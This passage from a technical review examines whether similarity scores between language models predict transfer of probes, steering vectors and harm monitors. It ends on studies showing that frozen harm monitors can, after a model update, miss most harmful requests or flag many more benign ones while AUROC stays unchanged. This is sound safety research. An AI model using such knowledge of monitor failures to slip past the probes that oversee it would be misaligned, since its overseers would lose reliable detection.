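Braun and colleagues went further with a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves more generally that as a network gets wider, the range of similarity scores it can have with a fixed reference while computing the same function grows up to a limit. Networks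 that compute entirely different functions can approach the same limits.

Such examples are a reason to treat two representations as the same if any invertible linear map relates them. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) supports this with an earlier form of Lee and Kondor's result that models with identical outputs have linearly related final activations. The earlier theorem requires sufficiently diverse data and outputs that match exactly. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, cites *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) for the caveat that models with nearly identical outputs can have dissimilar representations.

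The case for linear maps is strongest inside the attention step, which compares tokens by taking the dot product of a "query" vector and a "key" vector. Multiplying the first coordinate of every query by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every key by 10 leaves all these products unchanged. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles between queries are not properties of the model. They propose, as a minimum standard, that a claim about a model must hold under every change that the architecture can compensate for where the researcher reads the activations. In the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm, these changes include all rotations.

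But the linear definition can be far too permissive. A map that divides the harm coordinate by a million is still invertible, so the definition counts the two representations as the same, even though a probe with a penalty on large weights could hardly use the result. Researchers often test for linear similarity by using one network's activations to predict another's. Braun and colleagues found that this test can also mislead, because prediction quality depended mainly on the type of solution and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function. Networks that kept information irrelevant to their own task predicted other networks well because their activations contained more information to predict from.

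### When the axes matter

The nonlinear step in a layer usually acts on each coordinate separately, which can make individual axes meaningful. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that under some conditions, networks that match up to a linear map ("weak alignment") must also match axis by axis ("strong alignment").

Suppose network A has two units with inputs z₁ and z₂, followed by ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Network B's units receive the same inputs rotated by 45 degrees, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Before the ReLU, a rotation relates the two networks exactly. After the ReLU, A's outputs change slope where z₁ or z₂ is 0, while B's change slope where z₁ = z₂ or z₁ = −z₂. A linear map can't change where these slope changes occur, so the networks don't match in the next layer. Two networks that match linearly both before the ReLU and in the next layer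 must therefore have the same axes, up to order and scale.

The argument covers only units whose change of slope occurs within the data and affects the next layer. If a task requires at least m such units in a layer of width d, at least m/d of the axes must match. A second theorem shows that, in networks without redundant units, a linear match at the final layer implies matching axes in earlier layers, except at rare settings of the weights. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks have so little redundancy, and whether training tends to produce those rare settings.

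In language models, the theorem identifies meaningful axes inside the attention and MLP steps but not in the residual stream, which most probes take as input. Matching axes also don't guarantee a high CKA, because one network may contain more copies of a unit than the other. Replacing the phrasing unit with 100 copies has the same effect on the dot products as multiplying it by 10, so CKA would again be 0.24.

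CKA can also be high when the units are organised differently. CKA and Procrustes distance compare the rows of the activation matrix, one per input. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) associate this comparison with decoding in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They also compare the columns, one per unit, to see whether units fall into groups that respond to the same inputs, and call this the encoding side.

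Their main experiment used small networks that classify handwritten digits. For some of these, an extra training objective pushed hidden units to specialise in one digit, and accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. The first three rows of the table show similarity to the ordinary networks.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialised units |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes fit (R²) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
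| Similarity in how units are grouped | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The differences in CKA and Procrustes fit were not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. The loss of accuracy on blurred digits is small. Bertram and colleagues designed the extra objective to change the units, so the experiment shows that such a mismatch is possible but not how common it is. Their comparison of columns also assumes that individual units mean something. A rotation mixes the columns, so in a residual stream the same comparison would partly describe an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

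### Fixed readouts and further training

The fixed-readout definition is closest to what the owner of a deployed probe cares about, but it is too strict as a definition of what a model represents. Braun and colleagues let a linear network's weights drift at random among values that compute the same function. A linear decoder fitted at the start soon lost accuracy, although the network's outputs never changed. The definition is also narrow. If an update erased information about phrasing but left information about harm intact, a harm probe's scores would not change, even though a phrasing probe would no longer work.

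Even identical activations don't determine how a network will change with further training. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves this for the output head, the last matrix, which turns an activation a into a score for each possible label. Let e be the error, meaning the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The gradient for the head is the matrix eaᵀ, and the dot product of two gradients is

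(a·a′)(e·e′).

Suppose one task has the labels "yes" and "no", another has "true" and "false", and each task's probabilities cover only its own labels. Their error vectors e and e′ are then non-zero in different entries, so e·e′ = 0. The two tasks therefore update the head in perpendicular directions, even if every activation is the same and CKA is 1.

The proof concerns two tasks that share one model, although Sweeney describes the result as one about models. A test with Llama-3.1-8B shows that the result matters in practice. Every prompt ended with "The answer is", so the activation at that point was the same whichever pair of label words followed. Sweeney then tested how often each measure could identify the best pair to train on to improve performance on another pair. Activation similarity picked the right pair 20% of the time, which is chance level. A measure that combined activations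 with errors picked it 67% of the time, and one based on errors alone 72%. Across 100 ordinary text domains, where activations do differ, activation similarity did as well as the combined measure (both about 46%). The result therefore matters more to someone who expects training on one task to help with another than to someone using a probe that nobody retrains.

### Swapping activations between networks

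A concept may be readable from a network's activations even if the network never uses it. To test whether the network uses the concept, a researcher has to change the activations and observe the outputs. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) does this by moving part of an activation from one network into another.

The method learns a rotation for each network that collects the information behind its behaviour in the first few coordinates. If h_A and h_B are the two networks' activations, the new activation for network B is

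Q_B⁻¹ [(I − D) Q_B h_B + D Q_A h_A],

where Q_A and Q_B are the learned rotations (with an overall scale) and D keeps the first few coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Network B then continues from the new activation. In Grant's main task, a network sees between 1 and 20 objects and must produce the same number of responses. If A has seen five objects and B two, B should behave after the swap as if it had seen five. Grant tests swaps in both directions and within each network, and reports the success rate of the worst direction.

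Swaps worked well between recurrent networks, which carry a single state from token to token, even when the networks started from different random weights. They mostly failed between recurrent networks and small transformers, although CKA suggested considerable similarity. Grant attributes the failures to the transformers recomputing the count from the earlier tokens at every step, so overwriting the current activation doesn't change the count. The CKA scores reflected that both kinds of network track the count, but not that only the recurrent networks rely on the stored value.

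Intervention tests can also be too easy to pass. Model stitching, which joins two networks through a fitted map, replaces the whole activation instead of part of it. Grant found that stitching between recurrent networks worked almost perfectly with a rank-2 map, whereas swapping needed about four dimensions. A stitching map only has to produce one workable activation for each behaviour, and it can use directions that have no effect in the network they come from. Almudévar and Ortega found that stitching often works in only one direction, and according to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, a forward test alone can give a spurious match.

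Grant's swaps are stricter but not conclusive, because the method can't guarantee that the swapped part contains only information the network uses. The evidence from larger models is also limited. Grant fine-tuned some copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on toxic text and others on non-toxic text. For toxic copies, swapping activations worked better with other toxic copies than with non-toxic ones, but for non-toxic copies it worked about equally well with either kind.

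### From a high score to a working tool

People often reason that if two models have similar representations, a probe or steering vector built on one will work on the other. Written out in full, the inference needs several premises:

1. The two models arrange a sample of inputs in nearly the same way.
2. What they have in common includes the concept that the tool reads or writes.
3. The concept has the same direction in both models' coordinates.
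4. Scores along that direction have the same zero point and scale, so the old threshold keeps its meaning.
5. Later layers use the direction in the same way.
6. The inputs in deployment resemble the sample.

A high CKA or a small Procrustes distance shows only that two models meet the first definition. A probe also needs the second, third, fourth and sixth, and a steering vector depends most on the third and fifth. The table shows what each definition would provide if two models met it exactly.

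| Definition | Concept still readable (2) | Same direction (3) | Old threshold valid (4) | Same use by later layers (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same up to rotation | Yes | **No** | **No** | **No** |
| Same up to an invertible linear map | Yes, with a new probe | **No** | **No** | **No** |
| Same axes | Yes | Only after matching the units | **No** | **No** |
| Same under a fixed readout | Yes, by that probe | Close enough for that probe | Yes | **No** |
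| Same effect under intervention | If it affects the tested behaviour | Only if the test used no fitted map | **No** | Yes, for the tested behaviour |

None of the definitions establishes the sixth premise, because each compares the networks only on the inputs or interventions tested. Real models also never meet the first two definitions exactly. As the constructed cases showed, a score just below the maximum can conceal the loss of a quiet concept, which puts the second premise in doubt too.

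The third premise is plausible for a successor but not for an independently trained model. Even for a successor, we can't know whether it still holds without testing it.

### Arbitrary coordinates and fixed tools

Defenders of rotation invariance can reply that the third premise requires something that isn't a property of the model. If the network computes the same function in any rotated coordinate system, a measure that changes with the rotation describes the choice of coordinates.

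Karasan shows that a method's decisions can change when only the coordinates of a model's activations change. The method uses a language model's activations to decide whether a retrieved document contains the evidence for an answer. To choose how many principal components to use, it compares the activations with a version in which each coordinate's values have been shuffled separately, so the choice depends on the coordinates. Karasan rewrote five language models in rotated coordinates without changing their outputs, and a median of 26% of the method's decisions changed. Repeating the shuffling without rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions. Rotation-invariant scores stayed the same and were about as accurate.

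This argument about what a model represents is convincing, but a deployed probe is a stored list of numbers that are defined in the coordinates used to fit it. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) makes the general point that a measure's dependence on coordinates can be "either a bug or a feature", depending on the goal. It is a feature for someone using a frozen probe, because the probe also depends on the coordinates.

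Rotation-invariant measures become useful to that owner once the Procrustes rotation Q has converted the probe w to Qw. The converted probe's errors on the centred activations are

Xw − YQw = (X − YQ)w.

The length of this list of errors is at most the Procrustes distance multiplied by the length of w. In the earlier example, where the second network had lost phrasing, the distance was 2. The converted harm probe makes no errors there, while the errors of a converted phrasing probe have length 2, which equals the limit. This limit is not guaranteed to hold for the frozen probe, as the quarter turn showed.

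## Independently trained models: matching geometry in different coordinates

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and the same number of coordinates per layer, so a probe fitted on one will run on the other without adjustment. When Bakker and Louizos (2026) tried this in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, the probes performed at chance. Bakker and Louizos then described each activation by its angles to a shared set of examples. Rotating a model's activations does not change these angles, and probes fitted on them transferred well between the two models. So the models arrange inputs in similar ways but in unrelated coordinates.

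### Feature dictionaries from another seed

McCann studied this conflict in two sets of networks, where the networks within each set differ only in their random seed. The first set consists of transformers with 104,448 parameters each, which take a string of brackets and output how deeply the brackets are nested and whether the string is valid. The second consists of nine versions of Pythia-70m, a small public language model.

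McCann's main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of features for one model's activations. Its encoder maps an activation to a strength for each feature, usually zero. Its decoder has one vector per feature and rebuilds the activation by summing the vectors, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Explained variance measures how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for always using the mean activation, and negative for anything worse.

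McCann trained a dictionary on one seed and applied it to the other seeds' activations, first unchanged and then after a Procrustes rotation. In one group of small transformers, all five networks shared frozen input and output weights.

| | Small transformers, shared input and output weights | Small transformers, nothing shared | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 64 | 64 | 512 |
| Explained variance, unchanged dictionary | Below 0 | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
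| Explained variance after rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.965 to 0.987 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Distance of the rotation from the identity | 9.4 to 10.7 | 10.8 to 11.25 | 31.99 on average |
| Distance expected for a random rotation | 11.31 | 11.31 | 32.00 |

The unchanged dictionary clearly fails, but its recovery after rotation is weaker evidence of shared features than it looks. In the small transformers, the dictionary also reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise matched the activations' mean and covariance. A rotation that aligned only the two seeds' high-variance directions could therefore restore most of the score.

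A stricter test is whether each feature responds to the same tokens in both seeds. McCann ran one dictionary on two Pythia seeds and correlated each feature's strength in one seed with its strength in the other. The average correlation, depending on the layer, was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after. After rotation, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. Rotation recovers a good deal of shared structure, but many features still respond differently in the two seeds.

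The seeds also differ in how much they depend on each component. In the small transformers with shared input and output weights, McCann measured how much the loss rose when each of ten components was disabled. The correlation between these increases in two seeds was only 0.52 to 0.69. No rotation and reordering of the parts made the weights match either. McCann's seeds are different networks that have similar activations after a rotation, unlike the result of Ashkboos and colleagues' compensated rotation, which is the same network in new coordinates.

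### Is the rotation random?

McCann argues that the rotation between two seeds is a uniformly random one. The first piece of evidence is its distance from the identity matrix I, which leaves everything in place. For a rotation R in d dimensions,

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 trace(R).

Dividing the trace by d gives the average cosine between a coordinate axis and its rotated version. A random rotation has an average cosine near 0, so the distance should be about √(2d), or 32 in Pythia. The measured average of 31.99 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.0006.

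The other main evidence is the eigenvalues of R, which lie on a circle in the complex plane. McCann compared their positions with those of the eigenvalues of random rotations, across 56 combinations of seed pair and layer. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was 0.0027, and the test gave a p-value of 1.000.

A matrix can pass both tests without being random. One example is the matrix that moves every coordinate along by one place and puts the last coordinate first. In 512 dimensions, its distance from the identity is exactly 32 and its eigenvalues are evenly spaced around the circle. The p-value of 1.000 is not strong evidence either, because the test assumes independent draws, and the eigenvalues of a rotation are more evenly spread than independent draws would be.

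McCann rules out simple reorderings of this kind. The closest reordering of the coordinates was still 29.6 away from R, about as far as expected for a random matrix. Other structured rotations remain possible. But the average cosine is nearly 0, so a probe's old coordinates are useless in the new model whether or not the rotation is random.

McCann also compared an early and a late checkpoint of one Pythia training run at a single layer. The dictionary again failed when applied unchanged (−0.86), and rotation raised the score to 0.73. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, which McCann describes as about half the distance between seeds. By the formula above, this corresponds to an average cosine of 0.72. A shared starting point therefore preserved much of the coordinate system over a long run, but not enough for the dictionary to work without rotation.

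### Matching decoders and a random rotation

Earlier studies of sparse autoencoders compared dictionaries by matching each decoder vector in one with the most similar vector in the other. McCann did the same and found average cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.93 in the middle layers of Pythia, which would be unlikely under a random rotation.

Suppose a feature has the decoder vector f in one seed. If the other seed represents the same feature in coordinates rotated by R, its vector there is Rf. For a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the cosine between f and Rf typically has a magnitude of about 0.04. Even the best match among 4,096 unrelated vectors has a cosine of only about 0.16, far below 0.91.

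McCann's explanation, that the decoders line up while the encoder "reads from a rotated frame", doesn't show how both results can be true. The encoder and decoder of one dictionary work in the same coordinates, because the decoder has to rebuild the activation that the encoder read. If two decoders had nearly the same vectors, and matching vectors stood for the same features, the two seeds' activations would already agree without any rotation.

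Both dictionaries may have started training from the same random values, with decoder vectors that stayed close to those values. The vectors would then match regardless of what the two models had learned, and a high cosine wouldn't be evidence of shared features. Training the dictionaries again from different starting values would test this. The answer wouldn't affect McCann's findings that the unchanged dictionary failed and that it recovered after rotation, because McCann measured both without matching any decoder vectors.

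### Steering with an unrotated vector

McCann also computed steering vectors as differences of means in one seed and added them, unchanged, to the activations of other seeds. In the small transformers with shared input and output weights, the results fell into three groups:

- A vector that changes the reported nesting depth worked as well in the other seeds as in its own. The shared output weights fix the direction that stands for depth.
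- A vector that makes the network less likely to report an invalid string needed about four times the strength in the other seeds.
- A vector for closing brackets had no effect in its own seed at low strength but reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points in the others. McCann calls this transfer "inverted".

In Pythia, where the seeds share no weights, McCann tested vectors for sentiment, the choice between two names, and the size of numbers, and classed all three as inverted. Each vector changed the other seeds' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as its own seed's.

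"Inverted" is the wrong word for these results because McCann measured the change in Pythia's predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and so can't show whether a vector pushed the model towards positive or negative sentiment. A random rotation shouldn't cause a reversal either. It makes the other model's vector nearly perpendicular to the correct direction, so adding the vector should disturb Pythia without pushing it either way along the concept. Testing random vectors of the same length would show how much of the effect is just disturbance.

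The obvious remedy is to rotate the steering vector first. McCann recommends this but gives no results for it, and McCann's summary of the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, lists the improvement from rotation as a prediction.

### Rotating word vectors between model families

Murphy and Brostow tested rotated steering vectors on larger models from different developers. At a chosen layer, they gave each word the vector that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. If u is the model's output vector for the word, the steering vector is

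v = Jᵀu,

where J describes how a small change at the chosen layer affects the final activation, averaged over many texts. These vectors compare what directions do in each model, while ordinary activations compare how the models arrange their inputs.

Across 23 language models from five families, debiased CKA between the word vectors of different families rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. When Murphy and Brostow shuffled the words, CKA was 0.002. But part of the agreement doesn't depend on the layers in between, since the output vectors alone had a CKA of 0.64 and word vectors computed through untrained layers reached 0.57.

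Murphy and Brostow then fitted a Procrustes rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to transfer 300 other words. They excluded related forms, so the fitting set could not contain "dogs" if the test set contained "dog". They compared the rotation with ridge regression, which fits an unrestricted linear map with a penalty on large entries.

They judged a transferred vector by its effects on words other than its target. For example, pushing a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". The table gives the rank correlation, over 2,499 other words, between the effects of the transferred vector and those of the receiving model's own vector.

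| Map | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation with rescaling | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Unrestricted linear map | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | 0 or below | 0 or below |

The paper's headline figure, that a rotation recovers 92% of the best linear map's steering, is the ratio of these correlations (0.72/0.78 and 0.78/0.85). It doesn't mean the rotated vector is 92% as strong. The rotation was at least as good at producing the intended effect. In the middle layers it made the target word the top candidate 95.5% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the linear map. In late layers both maps raised the word's log-probability by the same amount.

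Even with a good map between two models, steering can have different side effects in each. When two models from different families were each steered with their own vector for the same word, the rank correlation between their side effects was only 0.44 to 0.51. A developer who has checked a steering vector's side effects in one model therefore needs to check them again in another.

A rotation can also perform almost as well as the best linear map when both perform poorly. Murphy and Brostow transferred vectors between language models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text. The rotation achieved 84% to 85% of the linear map's effect, but only 20% to 23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. Transfer worked much better with Qwen3-VL-2B, which was trained on both images and text. In 87% of tests, adding a rotated vector to its image activations made it name the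 wrong object, such as an elephant in a photo of a dog, compared with 99% for its own vectors.

### Shared anchors instead of a fitted map

A probe can also transfer between models without a fitted map. Both models process the same fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and each activation is described by its angle or cosine to each anchor's activation in the same model. With 300 anchors, every activation becomes a list of 300 numbers, whatever the width of the model. This list resembles a row of the matrix K in CKA. If two models differ only by a rotation, their lists are identical, so a probe fitted on one model's lists also works on the other's.

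Bakker and Louizos joined the activations from all layers into one vector before computing the angles, so nobody has to match layers between models. The new model only has to process the anchors once, without labels. The table gives AUROC averaged over target models. For the last column, they used the probe that had transferred best among the other models.

| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
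|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Correct answer, MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Unsafe response, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe response, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Maths solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

The anchors themselves reduce accuracy only slightly, as the two middle columns show. Transfer lowers accuracy by almost nothing on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but by more on the safety tasks. The losses were larger when Bakker and Louizos measured the share of positive cases caught at a 10% false-positive rate, which is closer to how a monitor works. The owner would also need to check the old threshold on harmless requests to the new model.

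Some transfers failed completely even though the new model contained the information. Transferred probes for predicting correct maths solutions scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while probes trained on that model reached about 0.79. On TruthfulQA, probes from every other model were near chance on Llama-3.2-3B, although its own probe worked well. Llama-3.2-3B was also the least accurate model on these questions, and across the trivia tests, transfer tended to be worse for less accurate models.

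*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) compares concept directions across models by expressing each direction as its cosines to 300 anchor prompts. The directions are differences of means for ten concepts, including refusal, sentiment and toxicity. For models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families, directions for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.79 in these coordinates, but their average cosine with Gemma's directions was 0.19. Kim and Han chose each model's layer to maximise this agreement, so 0.79 is probably somewhat too high.

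Detection followed the same pattern, with probes trained on the other families averaging an AUROC of 0.95 on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, and 0.74 on Gemma. Some contrasts were easy, since the toxic examples were online comments and the non-toxic ones were news stories. When both sides of a contrast came from the same collection of texts, scores for the four families other than Gemma ranged from 0.77 for emotion to 1.00 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

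Gemma also stands out in Murphy and Brostow's comparison, where its late-layer CKA with other families was 0.66 to 0.71. They used Gemma 3, while Kim and Han used Gemma 2, so the causes may differ. But a few coordinates of Gemma 3's word vectors had far more variance than the rest, unlike in the other models. Anchors remove the effect of rotations but not of stretches, so they don't correct for such coordinates.

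For steering, Kim and Han also had to turn an anchored direction back into an activation vector. Let H be the matrix whose rows are the centred, normalised anchor activations. A direction v becomes Hv in anchor coordinates, and Kim and Han convert it back by multiplying by Hᵀ, which gives HᵀHv instead of v. HᵀH is roughly proportional to the covariance of the anchors, so the new vector leans towards directions in which the anchors vary most.

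Kim and Han built a refusal vector from the converted vectors of four other models and added it to Mistral's activations. Changing its strength from strongly negative to strongly positive raised the refusal rate by 22 percentage points on familiar kinds of requests and by 43 and 46 points on two other test sets. Random vectors had little effect.

### Is a rotation enough?

McCann's results don't show whether a rotation is the best linear map, because the Procrustes method only considers rotations. Murphy and Brostow's comparison is better evidence because it includes an unrestricted linear map. They also test a rotation with rescaling, which equalises the variance within each model, rotates, and then restores the receiving model's variances. This comes within 0.01 of the unrestricted map, so most of what a rotation alone misses is differences in scale along particular directions.

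Normalisation explains only part of this success. RMSNorm rules out stretches of the residual stream, which fixes the angles within each model, but it doesn't force separately trained models to have the same angles. Murphy and Brostow suggest that models learn the same relations among concepts because they learn about the same world, but they leave testing this idea to future work.

The way ridge regression works also keeps the two maps close. If the rows of X and Y hold the centred vectors for the same words in the source and receiving models, the ridge map is

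W = Yᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹X.

As the penalty λ grows, W approaches a multiple of YᵀX. Setting the non-zero singular values of YᵀX to 1 gives the Procrustes rotation, so a strongly penalised linear map uses the same pairs of matching directions as the rotation but weights them differently. With a small penalty, the linear map can also stretch directions in which the source varies little, which helps if the data determine those directions well but otherwise adds noise.

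Several studies have used general linear maps without comparing them with rotations. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted an affine map from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B, using ten million tokens of general text for the base models. Refusal vectors transferred in either direction had about the same effect as the receiving model's own, although each plotted point is based on only 15 responses. Transferred vectors also changed the larger model's answers to multiple-choice questions in much the same way as its own vectors did.

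Both models come from one family and share a tokenizer, which makes this an easier case than Murphy and Brostow's. The result is also surprising, because Bello and colleagues added the map's offset p to the transferred steering vector, which pushes the model in the same extra direction for every concept. If the map sends an activation h to Ah + p, a difference between two activations should become A(h₁ − h₂), because p cancels.

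Their evidence for a universal set of features is weaker. They tried to predict the 16,384 decoder vectors of a dictionary for the smaller model from those of a dictionary for the larger one. They paired the vectors by their position in each list, but the order of features in separately trained dictionaries is arbitrary. The remaining error was about 114. If every decoder vector has length 1, as is common, their combined length is √16,384 = 128. A fit with 3,584 unrelated predictors would explain about 22% of the squared length by chance and leave an error of about 113. The reported error is therefore about what unrelated pairs of features would produce.

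Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, report that a linear map fitted for some concepts can transfer steering vectors for others, including from smaller to larger models. But Bello and colleagues note that Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in concurrent work, had mixed or negative results with affine maps and mainly used a nonlinear map.

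A rotation is a sensible first choice for transferring a steering vector between language models, and rescaling is worth adding if side effects matter. A general map needs more care because it transforms probes and steering vectors differently, as in Sadeghi and Becker's transfers to Gemma.

### What the fitting data supply

Fitting a map requires no labels for the concept, but the inputs must still be enough to locate it. In the quarter-turn example with four requests, suppose we know the old and new activations only for the two harmless requests, about Python and yoga. After centring, the true quarter turn, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a), and the reflection that sends (a, b) to (−a, b) both fit these activations perfectly.

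| Map fitted on the harmless requests | Converted harm probe | Scores for Python, yoga, killing a person, defamation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | (0, 1) | 2, 0, 4, 6 | 1 |
| Reflection | (−1, 0) | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 0.5 |

The fitting data don't favour the quarter turn over the reflection, but only the quarter turn transfers the harm probe correctly. Adding the defamatory article to the fitting data would rule out the reflection, even if the request weren't labelled as harmful. In a real model, the fitting texts also need to vary along the directions that the probe or steering vector uses, and general text may contain few examples of a rare kind of harm.

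The opposite problem arises when the fitting data contain the concept being tested. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer and colleagues fitted their maps on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors. Such a map could succeed by fitting those particular examples, without capturing any wider similarity between the models. Murphy and Brostow's test is better because it uses words that were left out of the fitting data.

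A rotation's score on the data used to fit it can also overstate how well two models match. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Murphy and Brostow found a fit of 0.77 for language models in late layers. Rotations fitted on wrongly paired words still scored 0.40, because a rotation in thousands of dimensions can fit many accidental patterns. When they used the rotations from wrongly paired words for steering, the side effects no longer resembled the receiving model's own.

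The amount of data needed depends on the task. Kim and Han found that detection worked well with 75 anchors, or with only two source models. But 300 centred anchors span at most 299 dimensions, so a steering vector rebuilt from them has no component in the remaining thousands. Those 299 dimensions may be enough for refusal or sentiment, which affect many kinds of text, but may be too few for a narrower concept.

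Probes can still work across models when many of the inputs are paired incorrectly. Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor in one model corresponded to which in the other, then tried to recover the pairs using only the distances between anchors. They matched 20.7% correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance, and probes applied with these pairs kept more than 90% of their original AUROC. Most of the mistaken matches were probably between anchors with similar meanings.

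How well the anchors cover the data seems to matter more. When both the model and the dataset changed, safety probes reached an AUROC of 0.796 when transferred from Toxic-chat, a collection of real conversations, to the curated prompts of BeaverTails, but only 0.651 in the other direction. The real conversations lay farther from the nearest BeaverTails anchors, so the angles described them less well. A monitor's owner could measure that distance on a new model's traffic, without labels, to detect when the anchors don't cover it.

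## Monitors after a model update

A probe needs a map or shared anchors to work on an independently trained model. An updated model starts with the earlier model's coordinates, so a monitor's owner can leave the old probe running. Three studies from 2026 tested old probes on updated models, and their results seem to conflict at first. Shire and Kim found monitors that ranked requests as well as before but raised several times as many false alarms. Tsatsos found probes that kept working although the harm direction had turned by up to 35 degrees. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found many probes that ranked requests much worse after an update, although the updated model still represented the concept.

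### More false alarms from a similar representation

Shire and Kim tested harm probes on 16 pairs of public language models, each made up of a model and a successor of the same size. For each pair, they fitted a probe on the earlier model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless requests, and applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the successor. They repeated the test for two pairs on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases.

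In the first nine cases, most successors are chat versions of base models, which are trained only to predict text. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. The other nine cases mostly compare a chat model with a later release, or one stage of chat training with the next. In these, the rate at least doubled in two cases and fell by more than half in one. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 cases. The table gives six examples.

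| Update | False-positive rate, relative to before | Harmful requests caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to its chat version | 17.4 times | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B to its chat version | 6.8 times | 41% to 68% | 0.920 to 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 times | 42% to 57% | 0.916 to 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to its chat version | 1.6 times | 37% to 43% | 0.909 to 0.913 |
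| Tulu 3 8B, preference-trained to final version | 0.9 times | 83% to 81% | 0.987 to 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, but the monitor also caught more harmful requests. (The multiple in the table is larger than the ratio of these two rates because it averages the ratios from 1,000 ways of splitting the harmless requests.) The failure in the last row is more dangerous. The monitor flagged far fewer requests and missed almost two thirds of the harmful ones, and its AUROC did not reveal this.

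The update from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B shows the clearest conflict between CKA and monitor performance. CKA between the two models was at least 0.993 at every layer, but the monitor's false-positive rate rose 2.5 to 4.7 times, depending on the split. For the Mistral update in the first row, the lowest CKA at any layer was 0.918. Another comparison had a CKA as low as 0.855 but less damage to the monitor, so CKA doesn't correctly rank the updates by damage. The constructed case with a constant shift would suggest this result.

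Many of the extra alarms would be for requests that only sound harmful. XSTest, a public set of test prompts, contains 250 such requests, including the one about killing a Python process. At a middle layer of Mistral-7B, the share of these requests that the frozen probe flagged rose from 5% to 48%.

We can't conclude that turning a base model into a chat model does more damage than later updates, because the input format also differed between the two kinds of update. In the first nine cases, Shire and Kim gave every model the bare text of the request, without the markers that chat models expect around a user's turn. In the other nine, they gave chat models those markers. Some updates also changed the model's settings. Llama-3.1, for example, encodes token positions differently so that it can read longer texts.

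*The Base Case*, an anonymous submission made public in October 2026, compares the two kinds of update more directly. According to Shire and Kim's summary, it follows probes through the post-training of OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, with a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate. They report that the probes' rankings held up but the false-positive rate at that threshold changed, and that it changed less after updates to an already post-trained model than after updates to the base model.

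The size of the problem also depends on the target rate. In Shire and Kim's study, 6 of the 18 monitors failed with a 5% target, and 11 failed with a 1% target. The same shift has a larger proportional effect further out in the tail. In the constructed case, a shift of half a standard deviation more than tripled a 1% rate, but it would make a 5% rate only two and a half times as high, at 12.6%.

### Two numbers behind the alarm rate

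Shire and Kim explain most of these changes with the mean and the standard deviation of the harmless scores. Let these be μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. Their two-moment model replaces each old score f(x) with

μ₁ + (f(x) − μ₀) σ₁/σ₀

and counts how many of the results reach the old threshold. It starts from the actual old scores, so it makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution.

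Suppose the old scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold that 1% of scores exceed is then 2.33. If an update raises the mean to 0.5, 3.4% of scores exceed it. If the update only increases the standard deviation to 1.2, 2.6% do. If it does both, the threshold is (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above the new mean, and 6.4% of scores exceed it.

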